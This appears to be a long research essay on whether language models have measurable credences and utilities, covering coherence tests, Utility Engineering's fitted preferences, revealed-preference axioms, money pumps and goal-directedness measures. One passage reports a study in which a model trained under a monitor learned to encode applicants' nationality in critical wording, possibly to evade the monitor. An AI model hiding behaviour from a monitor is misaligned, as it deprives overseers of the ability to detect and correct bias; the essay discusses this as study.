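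Probability theory also determines how much a credence should change when new evidence arrives. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B the properties of four invented proteins and the result of one measurement, which ruled out two of them and left the others with correct probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033. When Gemma answered immediately, it gave them 0.643 and 0.357. When it could reason first, it worked through the formulas and got both numbers right. This shows that it can do the calculation, which doesn't require having any opinion about proteins.

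Filbry and colleagues' game of twenty questions is more informative because it used the model's own numbers. The model judged how likely each animal was to fit each answer, and they compared its overall probabilities with those its separate judgements implied. Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it used reasoning, but all the models soon became inconsistent without it.

### People are incoherent too

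In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most people judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People also often violate additivity by giving probabilities that add up to more than 1 when they judge several exclusive possibilities one by one, such as the possible causes of a death.

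Zhu and Griffiths also found that repeated judgements by models, like those by people, varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale. This pattern would arise if each judgement were the proportion of yeses in a few mental samples. With ten samples, the standard deviation is 0.16 for an event with a probability of 0.5 and 0.09 for one with a probability of 0.1. The Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgement that Zhu and Griffiths apply to language models, adds that people adjust this proportion towards one half, and adjust it more when they have fewer samples. One version estimates the probability as $(k+1)/(n+2)$, where $k$ of $n$ samples are yeses. If an event comes up in 10% of samples, the average estimate from ten samples is 0.17. If a conjunction that includes this event comes up in 8% of samples but is judged from only three, the average estimate is 0.25, so the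 conjunction seems likelier than one of its parts.

This explanation doesn't fit all the recent models. GPT-OSS-120B repeated its answer exactly in 95% of cases, which would be unlikely if each answer rested on a few random samples. Potash also found no general bias towards conjunctions. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give a conjunction a higher probability than their other answers implied, but Gemini 3.8 Flash gave it a lower one.

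People who get the Linda problem wrong still think that Linda is probably a feminist, and that belief predicts what they would say about her politics and which petitions they would expect her to sign. Their error is a reason not to attribute exact probabilities to them, but nobody concludes from it that they have no beliefs about her. By Andrews and Sarkar's standard, a perfectly coherent person who rounded every answer to the nearest 5% could lose up to 2.5% of the stake to a bettor, about twelve times what GPT-OSS-120B lost on average. If such small incoherence ruled out credences, people would not have them either.

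Human errors follow a different pattern, though. People get the Linda problem wrong even with both statements in front of them, while current models contradict themselves mostly between chats and rarely within one. A person carries memories from one conversation to the next, so an interpreter can treat her answers on different days as reports from one continuing believer. The comparison with people therefore supports attributing rough credences to a model within one session better than it supports attributing them to the weights.

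### Does training for coherence reveal credences or create them?

Ordinary training scores a model on one answer at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* for also training models on sets of answers, with a reward when the answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gave a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain before this training, and gives 0.6 and 0.4 after it. The model may always have had a credence of 0.6 in rain and learned to report it coherently, or the training may have given it a credence it didn't have before.

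Rewarding coherence alone doesn't determine which number the model should change, since 0.4 and 0.6 would earn the same reward as 1 and 0. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains a model so that the rules it states predict its behaviour, leaves a similar choice open. If the model states a rule against some request but complies with it anyway, training can make the model either refuse the request or relax the rule.

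Paleka and colleagues made GPT-4o mini's forecasts more coherent without training the model. Their software asks the model related questions and adjusts its forecasts to fit one another. After four rounds, the average violation on negation fell from 0.036 to 0.004. The model itself did not change, so the added coherence is a property of the model and the software together.

In work that has not been peer reviewed, Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters by penalising it for every profit that a bettor could guarantee against it. The median incoherence on negated claims fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four training runs moved towards either probabilities of 0.5 for everything or extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. All four runs started from the same weights, so they should have ended in much the same place if the penalty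 had simply uncovered credences stored in those weights.

Dragonevskiy then added a reward for accuracy on claims whose truth he knew. Eight of ten runs now stayed sound by his criteria, and the model got 85% of facts outside its training set right, compared with 55% before. This looks more like revealing something already in the model, because training can't teach it facts that are missing from the training data. But runs with no penalty for incoherence reached 83%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training on true answers. He removed only exact duplicates from the test questions, so closely related sentences may have remained.

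Kim and colleagues trained the model to give immediately the probabilities that it would otherwise settle on after several answers. This greatly reduced the drift, but calibration improved in some of their tests and got worse in others. The method rewards the model for matching its settled probabilities whether or not they are its real opinion, so the method's success can't show that they are.

Coherence that nobody trained for would be better evidence. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues rewarded forecasting models only for accuracy, and that the models also did better on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks. The models may have learned to use one estimate for several related questions. But incoherent forecasts are less accurate on average, so rewarding accuracy puts some pressure on a model to be coherent even if it answers each question separately.

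A prediction made before training could help show whether training reveals a model's credences or creates them. Researchers would use a probe to estimate the model's confidence in rain, then train several copies on unrelated questions and check what probability each copy gave for rain. If the copies all moved to the probe's estimate, training would have revealed a credence. If each moved to a different value, training would have created whatever credences they now had. Those credences could still be real, just as a student who learns to reason consistently in a statistics course can leave with real opinions that she didn't have before.

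## How are utilities measured, and how well do they fit a model's choices?

Researchers measure a model's utilities by collecting many of its choices, looking for a set of utilities that would explain them, and seeing whether those utilities predict further choices. They test for consistency because no event could show that a model was wrong to prefer a horse to a kayak, whereas a 0.9 probability of rain can be checked against the weather.

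### From pairs of outcomes to numbers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this on a large scale. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, some affecting the model ("You receive a kayak") and others the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. They showed two outcomes at a time to each of 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. They also swapped the two outcomes and asked again, in case the model favoured one position.

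Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only a sample. After each batch of answers, their software picked new pairs of outcomes that had close estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

They then fitted a random utility model, which treats choices as the result of utilities plus noise. Their version is named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome $x$ varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with average $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and that the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

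$$P_{xy} = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. It is 0.5 at zero and about 0.84 at one.

Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak 10 times out of 10 when the horse is option A, and 4 times out of 10 when it is option B, which is 14 out of 20 overall, or 70%. It picks the kayak over $10 in 16 cases out of 20, or 80%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we give every outcome a variance of ½, so that the square root is 1. Since $\Phi(0.52)$ is about 0.70 and $\Phi(0.84)$ is about 0.80, the horse's utility must be 0.52 above the kayak's, and the kayak's 0.84 above that of the $10. If we set the $10 at zero, the kayak is at 0.84 and the horse at 1.36. From these utilities we can predict a choice we haven't tested yet. The model should pick the horse over the $10 with a probability of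 $\Phi(1.36)$, or about 91%, so a count near 18 out of 20 would support the fit.

If the model usually took the $10 over the horse, the three choices would form a cycle, and no utilities could reproduce it. Under the formula, the model chooses one outcome over another more than half the time only if the first has a higher average utility, and this can't be true of every choice in a cycle.

The gaps between these utilities measure how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, which can differ from how much better that outcome is. A person will take £11 over £10 every time, even though the extra pound hardly matters to her, yet may waver for weeks between two houses that would give her very different lives. Mazeika and colleagues used lotteries to test whether the utilities measured more than reliability. If the utilities also describe how the model weighs risks, a 50% chance of $100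 and a 50% chance of nothing should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. More capable models came closer to this pattern, including when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was compared with a weighted average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning.

### What the fits found

Mazeika and colleagues drew random sets of three outcomes and counted how often a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. The rate was below 1% in the largest models, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce. Larger models also chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices more accurately. Probes trained on a model's internal activity as it read a single outcome's description could also predict the utilities, almost as well as the direct fit in larger models.

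The utilities of different models also became more alike as the models grew. The researchers suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. If so, the models may have learned similar preferences from that text, or they may all have learned to estimate which outcomes people generally consider better. Either would lead to few preference cycles and accurate predictions.

The utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed largely the same under superficial changes to the prompt. They correlated strongly across seven languages, and across prompts with typing errors, reworded questions or different option labels. Putting the question after a long software-engineering task made little difference.

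Changing the persona greatly changed the fitted utilities. The researchers told a Llama model that it was a particular American politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The correlation was 0.98 between the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but 0.13 between those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump. One set of weights can therefore produce orderly sets of utilities that have little in common.

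### Does a forced choice create the preference?

A model forced to choose between owning a horse and a new national carbon tax may pick a letter only because it has to, as might a person who finds the question absurd. The usual defence of forced choices is that economists often use them with people, and that a random utility model represents indifference as a 50–50 split. If most answers were arbitrary, they would also produce many cycles of preference, and the fitted utilities would predict nothing.

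That defence rules out arbitrary answers, but the model may still work out its ranking only when someone asks it this kind of question. Similarly, a person with no interest in dogs could judge a dog show quite consistently after reading the breed standards.

A model's choice can also depend on the order in which the options are presented. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labelled A. With $10,000 it always took the money, and with $1,000 it always took the car. They infer that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always picking A when it has to choose one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to favour B instead. As further evidence, they report that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit much better in a wide range of models.

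But averaging should improve the fit whatever causes the order effect. Suppose a model slightly prefers the car but has a strong habit of answering "A". It will choose A in both orders, so the average will be 50–50 even though the model is not indifferent. Averaging improves the fit by removing the effect of the habit, but it also hides the slight preference. The result supports the practice of averaging, but it doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or has a weak preference that the habit overrides.

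### Ten lives for one?

The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model never stated this ratio. Mazeika and colleagues derived it from choices between saving different numbers of people in different countries from terminal illness. For each country $X$ they fitted a curve to the utilities of saving $N$ people,

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

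and left out cases where the curve fitted badly. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another.

If two countries share the same slope $a$, setting their utilities equal gives

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}.$$

Suppose the gap $b_2 - b_1$ is 0.92. The exchange rate is then about three to one if the slope is 0.8, about ten to one if it is 0.4, and about a hundred to one if it is 0.2. The slope measures how strongly the model's choices respond to the number of people saved. So if a model's choices show the same mild difference between countries but respond only weakly to the number saved, the model will appear to value one country's lives far less than another's.

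The measured utilities also depend on how the question is worded. The prompt asks which of two states of the world the model prefers, without saying that choosing one group means the other dies. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and judge which is more welcome. One critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with prompts that stated who would be saved and who would die under each option. The differences in how the models valued people of different nationalities and religions became much smaller.

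The team replied that they had meant the options as news, to be judged against a normal background, and that a prompt that says who dies describes different states of the world. They had also found that the exchange rates came much closer to one to one when a model could reason before answering. They accepted that the models have no *single* utility function, but maintained that the models have utilities in a meaningful sense, which depend on how much the model can think before answering.

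That is a reasonable position, but it supports a narrower claim than the one that made the result famous. GPT-4o showed a ten-to-one ratio when it answered a question worded in a particular way with a single letter and no reasoning. Saying that it values American lives at a tenth of Japanese lives suggests that it would also use this ratio to compare charities, for instance, or to set safety standards for a factory. The experiment did not test whether fitted utilities carry over to such decisions.

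A similar doubt applies to the finding that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. In a smaller rerun, GPT-4o-mini ranked extra years of healthy life for "you" well above the same years for "you" described as an AI assistant, so it may have read the plain "you" as a person.

### Afriat's theorem and the efficiency index

Economists have an older test that uses spending instead of paired outcomes. Suppose a model has £10 to spend on apples and loaves. On Monday apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday apples cost £2 and loaves £1, and it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves.

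On Monday the model could have bought Tuesday's basket for £8 and spent the remaining £2 on more food. If it always prefers more food to less, it must prefer Monday's basket to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday it could have bought Monday's basket for £8, so it must also prefer Tuesday's basket to Monday's. No utility function that always increases with more food can explain both purchases.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference extends this to chains of purchases. If a series of such comparisons shows that an agent likes basket $x$ at least as much as basket $y$, the agent must never have bought $y$ when $x$ was cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies this condition exactly when some utility function explains all of them. As Andrews notes, many utility functions may explain the same purchases.

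A set of purchases either passes or fails the test, so Afriat also proposed an efficiency index to measure how badly it fails. To calculate the index, we count a basket as affordable only if it costs no more than a fraction $e$ of the money spent. The index is the largest $e$ at which the conflicts disappear. In the example, each rejected basket cost £8 out of £10, so the index is 0.8. A score of 1 normally means that the purchases are consistent, but Andrews points out that inconsistent purchases can also score 1 if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one.

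Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 this test in 2023, with budgets for risky investments, payments at different times, gifts to others, and food. Andrews reports average scores above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the test was easier than the score suggests because it used only two goods at a time and fairly few budgets. With two goods, any longer cycle of preferences contains a conflict between two purchases, so the test can't detect an agent whose choices are consistent in pairs but not over a longer chain. A program that always spends half its money on each good would also score a perfect 1, whatever the goods were.

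Tests with more goods and budgets are harder to pass. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 satisfied the axiom, and the average index was 0.870. We can't compare this average directly with GPT-3.5's score because the tasks were different. Aguiar and Kashaev also cite evidence that the index depends heavily on the experiment's design.

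Andrews reports a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to adopt a specialist persona, such as a biotechnology expert or an economist, made its choices substantially less consistent with the axiom.

### Testing the axioms one at a time

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms also cover choices between lotteries. Tak and colleagues tested all four axioms in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026). To test completeness, they asked models to choose between two options presented in both orders, and counted an answer like "undecidable", or a choice that changed with the order, as a violation. To test independence, they mixed the same third lottery into both options and checked whether the model's preference reversed.

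Andrews summarises Tak and colleagues' results as widespread violations, with much better compliance from models that reason more before they answer. Better arithmetic may explain part of this difference. In the continuity and independence tests, the models were told to act as agents who maximise money. Following that instruction correctly shows that a model can apply a goal it has been given, which a simple calculator program could also do. It tells us little about what the model prefers when nobody gives it a goal.

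The result of a completeness test depends on how the model's choices are interpreted. When GPT-4o picks option A whether A is the car or the $3,000, *Sparks of Rationality* would count this as a violation of completeness, while Mazeika and colleagues would count it as indifference, which is compatible with completeness.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applied six tests to models' choices between investment portfolios. The models largely followed the axioms, and most were almost perfect on completeness. They did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change how the first two compare. This is a problem for utilities that researchers have fitted to choices between pairs, because a model that prefers a horse to a kayak when these are the only options may no longer do so when a bicycle is also available.

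### Transitive in what sense?

When choices vary from one session to the next, the definition of transitivity has to allow for that variation. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used two definitions. Under weak stochastic transitivity, an agent that picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must pick A over C at least half the time. Under the mixture model, the agent's ranking may differ on each occasion, but each ranking must be transitive.

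A model can pass a test of transitivity within sessions and fail one across sessions. Suppose a third of its sessions rank three gambles A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each session's preferences are transitive, but across sessions the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The preferences therefore form a cycle if we attribute them to the weights, but not if we attribute them to individual sessions.

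Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles that Amos Tversky and later psychologists had designed to expose cycles in people's preferences. In one set, the gambles are a 7/24 chance of $5.00, an 8/24 chance of $4.75, and so on down to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. A person choosing between neighbouring gambles may ignore the small difference in probability and take the larger prize, but consider the probabilities when choosing between the first and last.

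Only 11 of 600 statistical tests gave substantial evidence of a violation, 10 of the mixture model and 1 of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 involved models that developers had further trained to converse or follow instructions, and 7 came from one small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Changing the format of the question alone also affected the results. Six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave probabilities as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign.

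However, a model can pass these tests without having real preferences. A model that always answered "Gamble 1" would pick each gamble half the time once the researchers combined the two orders, and a 50% rate for every pair violates neither definition. This may partly explain why the models without the extra training never failed.

A stricter test also requires decisive choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models moral dilemmas at six levels of severity, each presented in two orders, which produced 60 sets of choices. One ranking of moral principles fitted the majority choices in 60% of the sets, but the model also followed that ranking at least nine times out of ten in only 13% of them. GPT-5.2 did best, but even it had a single ranking in only 10 of its 12 sets and followed it decisively in 6, so a ranking that fits one level of severity or order of presentation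 may not fit another.

### Money pumps

The traditional argument for having transitive preferences is that others can exploit an agent whose preferences form a cycle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells a story from the 1950s about a job candidate and three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C for the extra prestige, but prefers C to A because it pays so much more.

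She holds contract A. The dean hints that $20 would get her C, which she prefers, so she pays. She then pays $20 to swap C for B and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the offers.

A candidate who knew the dean's plan could protect herself by stopping at C. She would realise that if she took B, she would soon pay to return to A. Swapping C for B would therefore amount to swapping C for A at extra cost, which she doesn't want.

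Gustafsson replies that other money pumps work even on agents with foresight. For example, the dean might first offer the candidate contract A for $20. If she declines, he will offer her B for free, and if she declines that too, she can have either A or C for free. She can predict that she would choose C at the last step, so she would take B at the second step because she prefers it to C. Her first decision is therefore between A for $20 and B for free. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays $20 for a contract she could have had for free by declining both offers and then choosing A.

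Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues observed in 2025 that cyclic preferences make language models directly exploitable in this way. Even a low rate of cycles gives an exploiter many to use. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, so if 0.5% of those sets were cyclic, there would be about 100,000 cycles. But many of these would involve outcomes that the model chooses almost equally often, and might disappear if someone asked again.

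A money pump that uses a fresh session for each trade has the same weakness as a Dutch book across sessions, because the exploiter knows more than the model. Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole scheme in advance. To test whether the model's preferences are irrational in his sense, researchers would have to describe all the trades in one session and see whether the model still paid.

### Must an agent rank everything?

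Writers on AI safety have often argued that advanced systems will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if they maximise expected utility. Critics object that no theorem shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, isn't about exploitation, while money-pump arguments need further assumptions, and the one used to derive completeness is especially doubtful.

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, in which case any small improvement to one will make the agent prefer it. Or the agent may have what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. Suppose a woman can't decide between a career as a lawyer and one as a cellist. If the law firm adds a £1,000 signing bonus, she still can't decide, although she prefers the law job with the bonus to the same job without it.

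Now suppose she holds the law firm's offer with the bonus. She can keep it or give it up, and if she gives it up, she must choose between the orchestra and the law firm without the bonus. She has no preference against giving it up, since she might take the orchestra. Once she has given it up, she has no preference against choosing the law firm without the bonus. If she does both, she ends up with the same job and £1,000 less.

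Her preferences don't force her to do this, and Gustafsson accepts that it would be a poor scheme for an exploiter. He argues that the sequence of choices would be irrational, and that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice unless the agent's preferences or credences are already at fault. He also holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. When the woman decides between the orchestra and the law firm, the bonus is already gone, so neither choice is irrational. He concludes that the fault lies in the gap in her preferences.

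Critics answer that she can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she has given up the law job with the bonus, she would refuse the same job without it and join the orchestra. This never makes her act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer the law job to the orchestra. If her preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades she will be offered, the policy protects her from every money pump of this kind.

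So the dispute is about whether a rational agent may take its past options into account. Gustafsson has a case about what rationality requires, since it does seem odd to refuse a job because of a bonus that is no longer available. But the critics have the better argument about how an AI system will actually behave, because a designer could build the policy into a system or training could produce it. The dispute also affects the other axioms. Gustafsson says that his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all rely on completeness, although his argument against cycles doesn't.

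The policy requires memory. A model that handles each trade in a new session has no record of what it turned down before, so it could still lose the bonus. An agent that keeps such a record could avoid this without ranking the two careers.

### One utility function or several?

A good statistical fit can't show that a model has complete preferences, because a random utility model can represent a gap in preferences as high variance. Suppose a model always takes the law job with the bonus over the one without, but splits its choices about evenly between either law job and the orchestra. Suppose we assign the plain law job an average utility of 0 and the one with the bonus 3, each with a variance of 1, and assign the orchestra an average of 1.5 and a variance of 100. The predicted choices are then the law job with the bonus over the plain one 98% of the time, the law job with the bonus over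 the orchestra 56% of the time, and the plain law job over the orchestra 44% of the time. These predictions fit the model's choices closely, but the orchestra's utility of 1.5 means very little, because changing it to 0 or 3 would hardly affect them.

A set of utility functions describes an agent with gaps in its preferences better than any single function does. Some functions in the set rank the orchestra above both law jobs and others rank it below both, but all of them rank the law job with the bonus above the one without. The agent prefers one option to another only when every function in the set agrees. Researchers couldn't narrow this set to a single function by observing more choices, as they could with a range that reflects a shortage of data.

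GPT-4o's choice between a car and money could be an example of this. It took the car over $1,000 and took $10,000 over the car, but at $3,000 it always answered "A", whichever option was listed first. If it was exactly indifferent at $3,000, an offer of $3,100 should have been enough to make it choose the money in both orders. If it kept answering "A" up to $9,000, it may have had a gap several thousand dollars wide, or a weak preference hidden by its habit of answering "A". The token probabilities could help distinguish these two explanations. With a hidden preference, the probability of choosing the money should rise steadily with the amount, while with a gap it should stay roughly flat until the money was clearly better.

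## Do the attributed credences and utilities predict what a system does in new settings?

If GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 because it values the car more, that preference should also help us predict what it does when it isn't answering a multiple-choice question. Dennett's criterion was reliable prediction over a wide range of behaviour, so an attribution has to predict behaviour that we didn't use to infer it.

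To measure this, a researcher fits credences and utilities to one set of a system's choices and uses them to give a probability to each choice in a second set. She then does the same with a rival that assigns the system no goals. If the two hypotheses give choice $a_i$ the probabilities $P_{\text{stance}}(a_i)$ and $P_{\text{rival}}(a_i)$, the average gain in bits per choice is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{stance}}(a_i)}{P_{\text{rival}}(a_i)}.$$

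Suppose the fitted credences and utilities give a probability of 0.8 to each choice a model later makes between two insurance policies. The gain over a coin toss is 0.68 bits per choice. But if the rule "it takes the cheaper policy" gives each choice a probability of 0.75, the gain over that rule is only 0.09 bits, so the rule alone could account for most of the predictive success.

The second set of choices must also differ enough from the first. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes and predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, but the held-out pairs were of the same kind and in the same format. The researchers then used the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reported a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

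### An agent or a device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, put an agent hypothesis and a goal-free rival into direct competition. They considered a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route but sometimes makes a wrong move. A device has no goal, and its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. An observer who starts with even odds and then sees a series of moves $y$ can apply Bayes' rule:

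$$P(\text{agent} \mid y) = \frac{M_g(y)}{M_g(y) + M_d(y)}$$

Here $M_g(y)$ is the probability of the moves $y$, averaged over agents with different goals and error rates, and $M_d(y)$ is the same probability averaged over devices. We can break each average into predictions of the next move from the moves so far, so a hypothesis does well only if it predicts each move from the earlier ones.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves had a probability of $e^{-18.01}$ under the device hypothesis and $e^{-37.48}$ under the agent hypothesis. That is about 49% per move for the device and 22% for the agent, which is worse than the 25% from guessing at random among four directions. The odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to one.

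Whether the observer judges the triangle to be an agent or a device depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In one case the triangle started towards the magenta balloon but turned towards the green one partway there. Modelling the triangle as an agent with a single fixed goal predicted this path much worse than modelling it as a device ($e^{-92.1}$ against $e^{-64.5}$), but modelling it as an agent that could switch goals predicted the path far better than either ($e^{-30.3}$).

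The comparison also favors one hypothesis even when neither explains the behavior. After 100 random moves, it gave a 92% probability that the system was a device. But uniform guessing among the four moves would have given that sequence a probability of $4^{-100}$, or $e^{-138.6}$, which is higher than the $e^{-141.6}$ under the device hypothesis and the $e^{-144.1}$ under the agent hypothesis. The comparison should therefore include uniform guessing as a third hypothesis.

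The comparison also depends on which programs count as devices. If every possible program does, one of them works out what an agent would do and does it, so the agent hypothesis can win by no more than a fixed margin, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices that need a lot of computing time, or taking the observer's limits into account. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents can be told apart from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle.

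### How goal-directed is a mouse?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much better an observer can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by guessing. Their simplest example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time.

The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese doesn't say how good the mouse is at getting it. So for each level of success, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, and then choose whichever of these predicts the mouse best. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness:

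$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{m \in M_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln m(D \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{N_D}\right)\right]$$

Here $U$ is the goal, $\pi$ is the mouse's actual behaviour, and $M_U$ is the family of model behaviours. For each decision $D$, the mouse observes $s$ and has $N_D$ options. In the example, the best model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

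A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. Doubling the utilities doesn't change these scores. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent avoidance also counts as goal-directed.

Guessing is a weak baseline, though. A clockwork mouse that turned towards any smell of cheese would also score 0.69, and Orseau and colleagues' device hypothesis would predict its behaviour just as well as attributing a goal to it would.

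MacDermott and colleagues also tested players that moved optimally around a grid towards a goal region. Enlarging the region lowered the players' score for the true goal, because reaching a larger region is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when the researchers' algorithm could choose which goal to score. The players always went to the nearest goal squares, so the algorithm inferred that they wanted only those. An observer who relied on this inferred goal would wrongly expect a player to give up if something blocked the nearest squares.

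As with utilities, the researcher has to choose which outcomes could count as goals. Otherwise, any consistent system will get the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would not be very insightful. They also warn that a false goal may predict well until the situation changes. For example, if the cheese always lay next to a lamp, wanting the lamp and wanting the cheese would get equal scores, and we would have to move the lamp to tell them apart.

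Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that presents the same problem. Researchers trained it to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. We could say that it wants to signal their nationality and believes the monitor would catch an open mention, or that their nationalities trigger critical wording as a reflex. Both hypotheses fit the summaries, but they might predict different behaviour if researchers told the model that the monitor was switched off, since a model that was evading the monitor could then mention nationality openly. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say that only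 further investigation could settle the question.

### From stated probabilities to decisions

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested whether a credence inferred from some of a model's answers predicts its decisions. The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who the werewolf is in the party game Werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment would go. For each case, three prompts asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision.

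The researchers inferred one number $z$ between 0 and 1 for each case from the three judgments of likelihood and used it to predict the decisions. They also used the decisions to predict the judgments. For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ordered 80–95% of comparable pairs of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Replacing $z$ with two numbers brought no detectable improvement.

The harder test used decisions in a framing that the fitted model had never seen. Some prompts told the model to act above a certain probability, some gave the costs of the two possible errors, and some offered a bet. For an agent that maximises expected points, these three instructions are equivalent:

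- Act if the probability is above one third.
- Treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.
- Accept a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't.

If $\tau$ is the threshold an instruction implies, the researchers assumed that

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha + \beta\left(\ln\frac{z}{1-z} - \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for all three framings. Even in a new framing and a new subject area, the predictions for the most capable models ranked nearly all pairs of cases correctly and explained roughly 60–80% of the variation in decisions. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Weaker models also often needed a higher probability before they would act if the prompt described the action as a bet, an effect that had largely disappeared in the strongest one.

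This is good evidence that credences help predict what strong models do. It is only weak evidence about their utilities, because most of the prompts told the models which errors to avoid. The features of a case could also explain part of the success. If a patient is 80 and has diabetes, any sensible observer would expect a model to state a high probability and order the test. A demanding baseline would therefore predict one model's decisions from another model's probabilities for the same patients. Only an improvement over that baseline would be evidence of a credence peculiar to the first model.

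Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for information that affects a model's decisions but is missing from its stated probabilities. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, with 200 cases in each. The models stated a probability of illness in one session and, in another, diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred. If the stated probability $p$ is the credence behind the decision, then the decision should tell us nothing more about who is ill:

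$$P(\text{ill} \mid p, \text{decision}) = P(\text{ill} \mid p)$$

Suppose a model assigns each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses the illness in 40 patients, and 20 of those 40 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. Its diagnoses therefore help predict who is ill, even though it assigned every patient the same probability.

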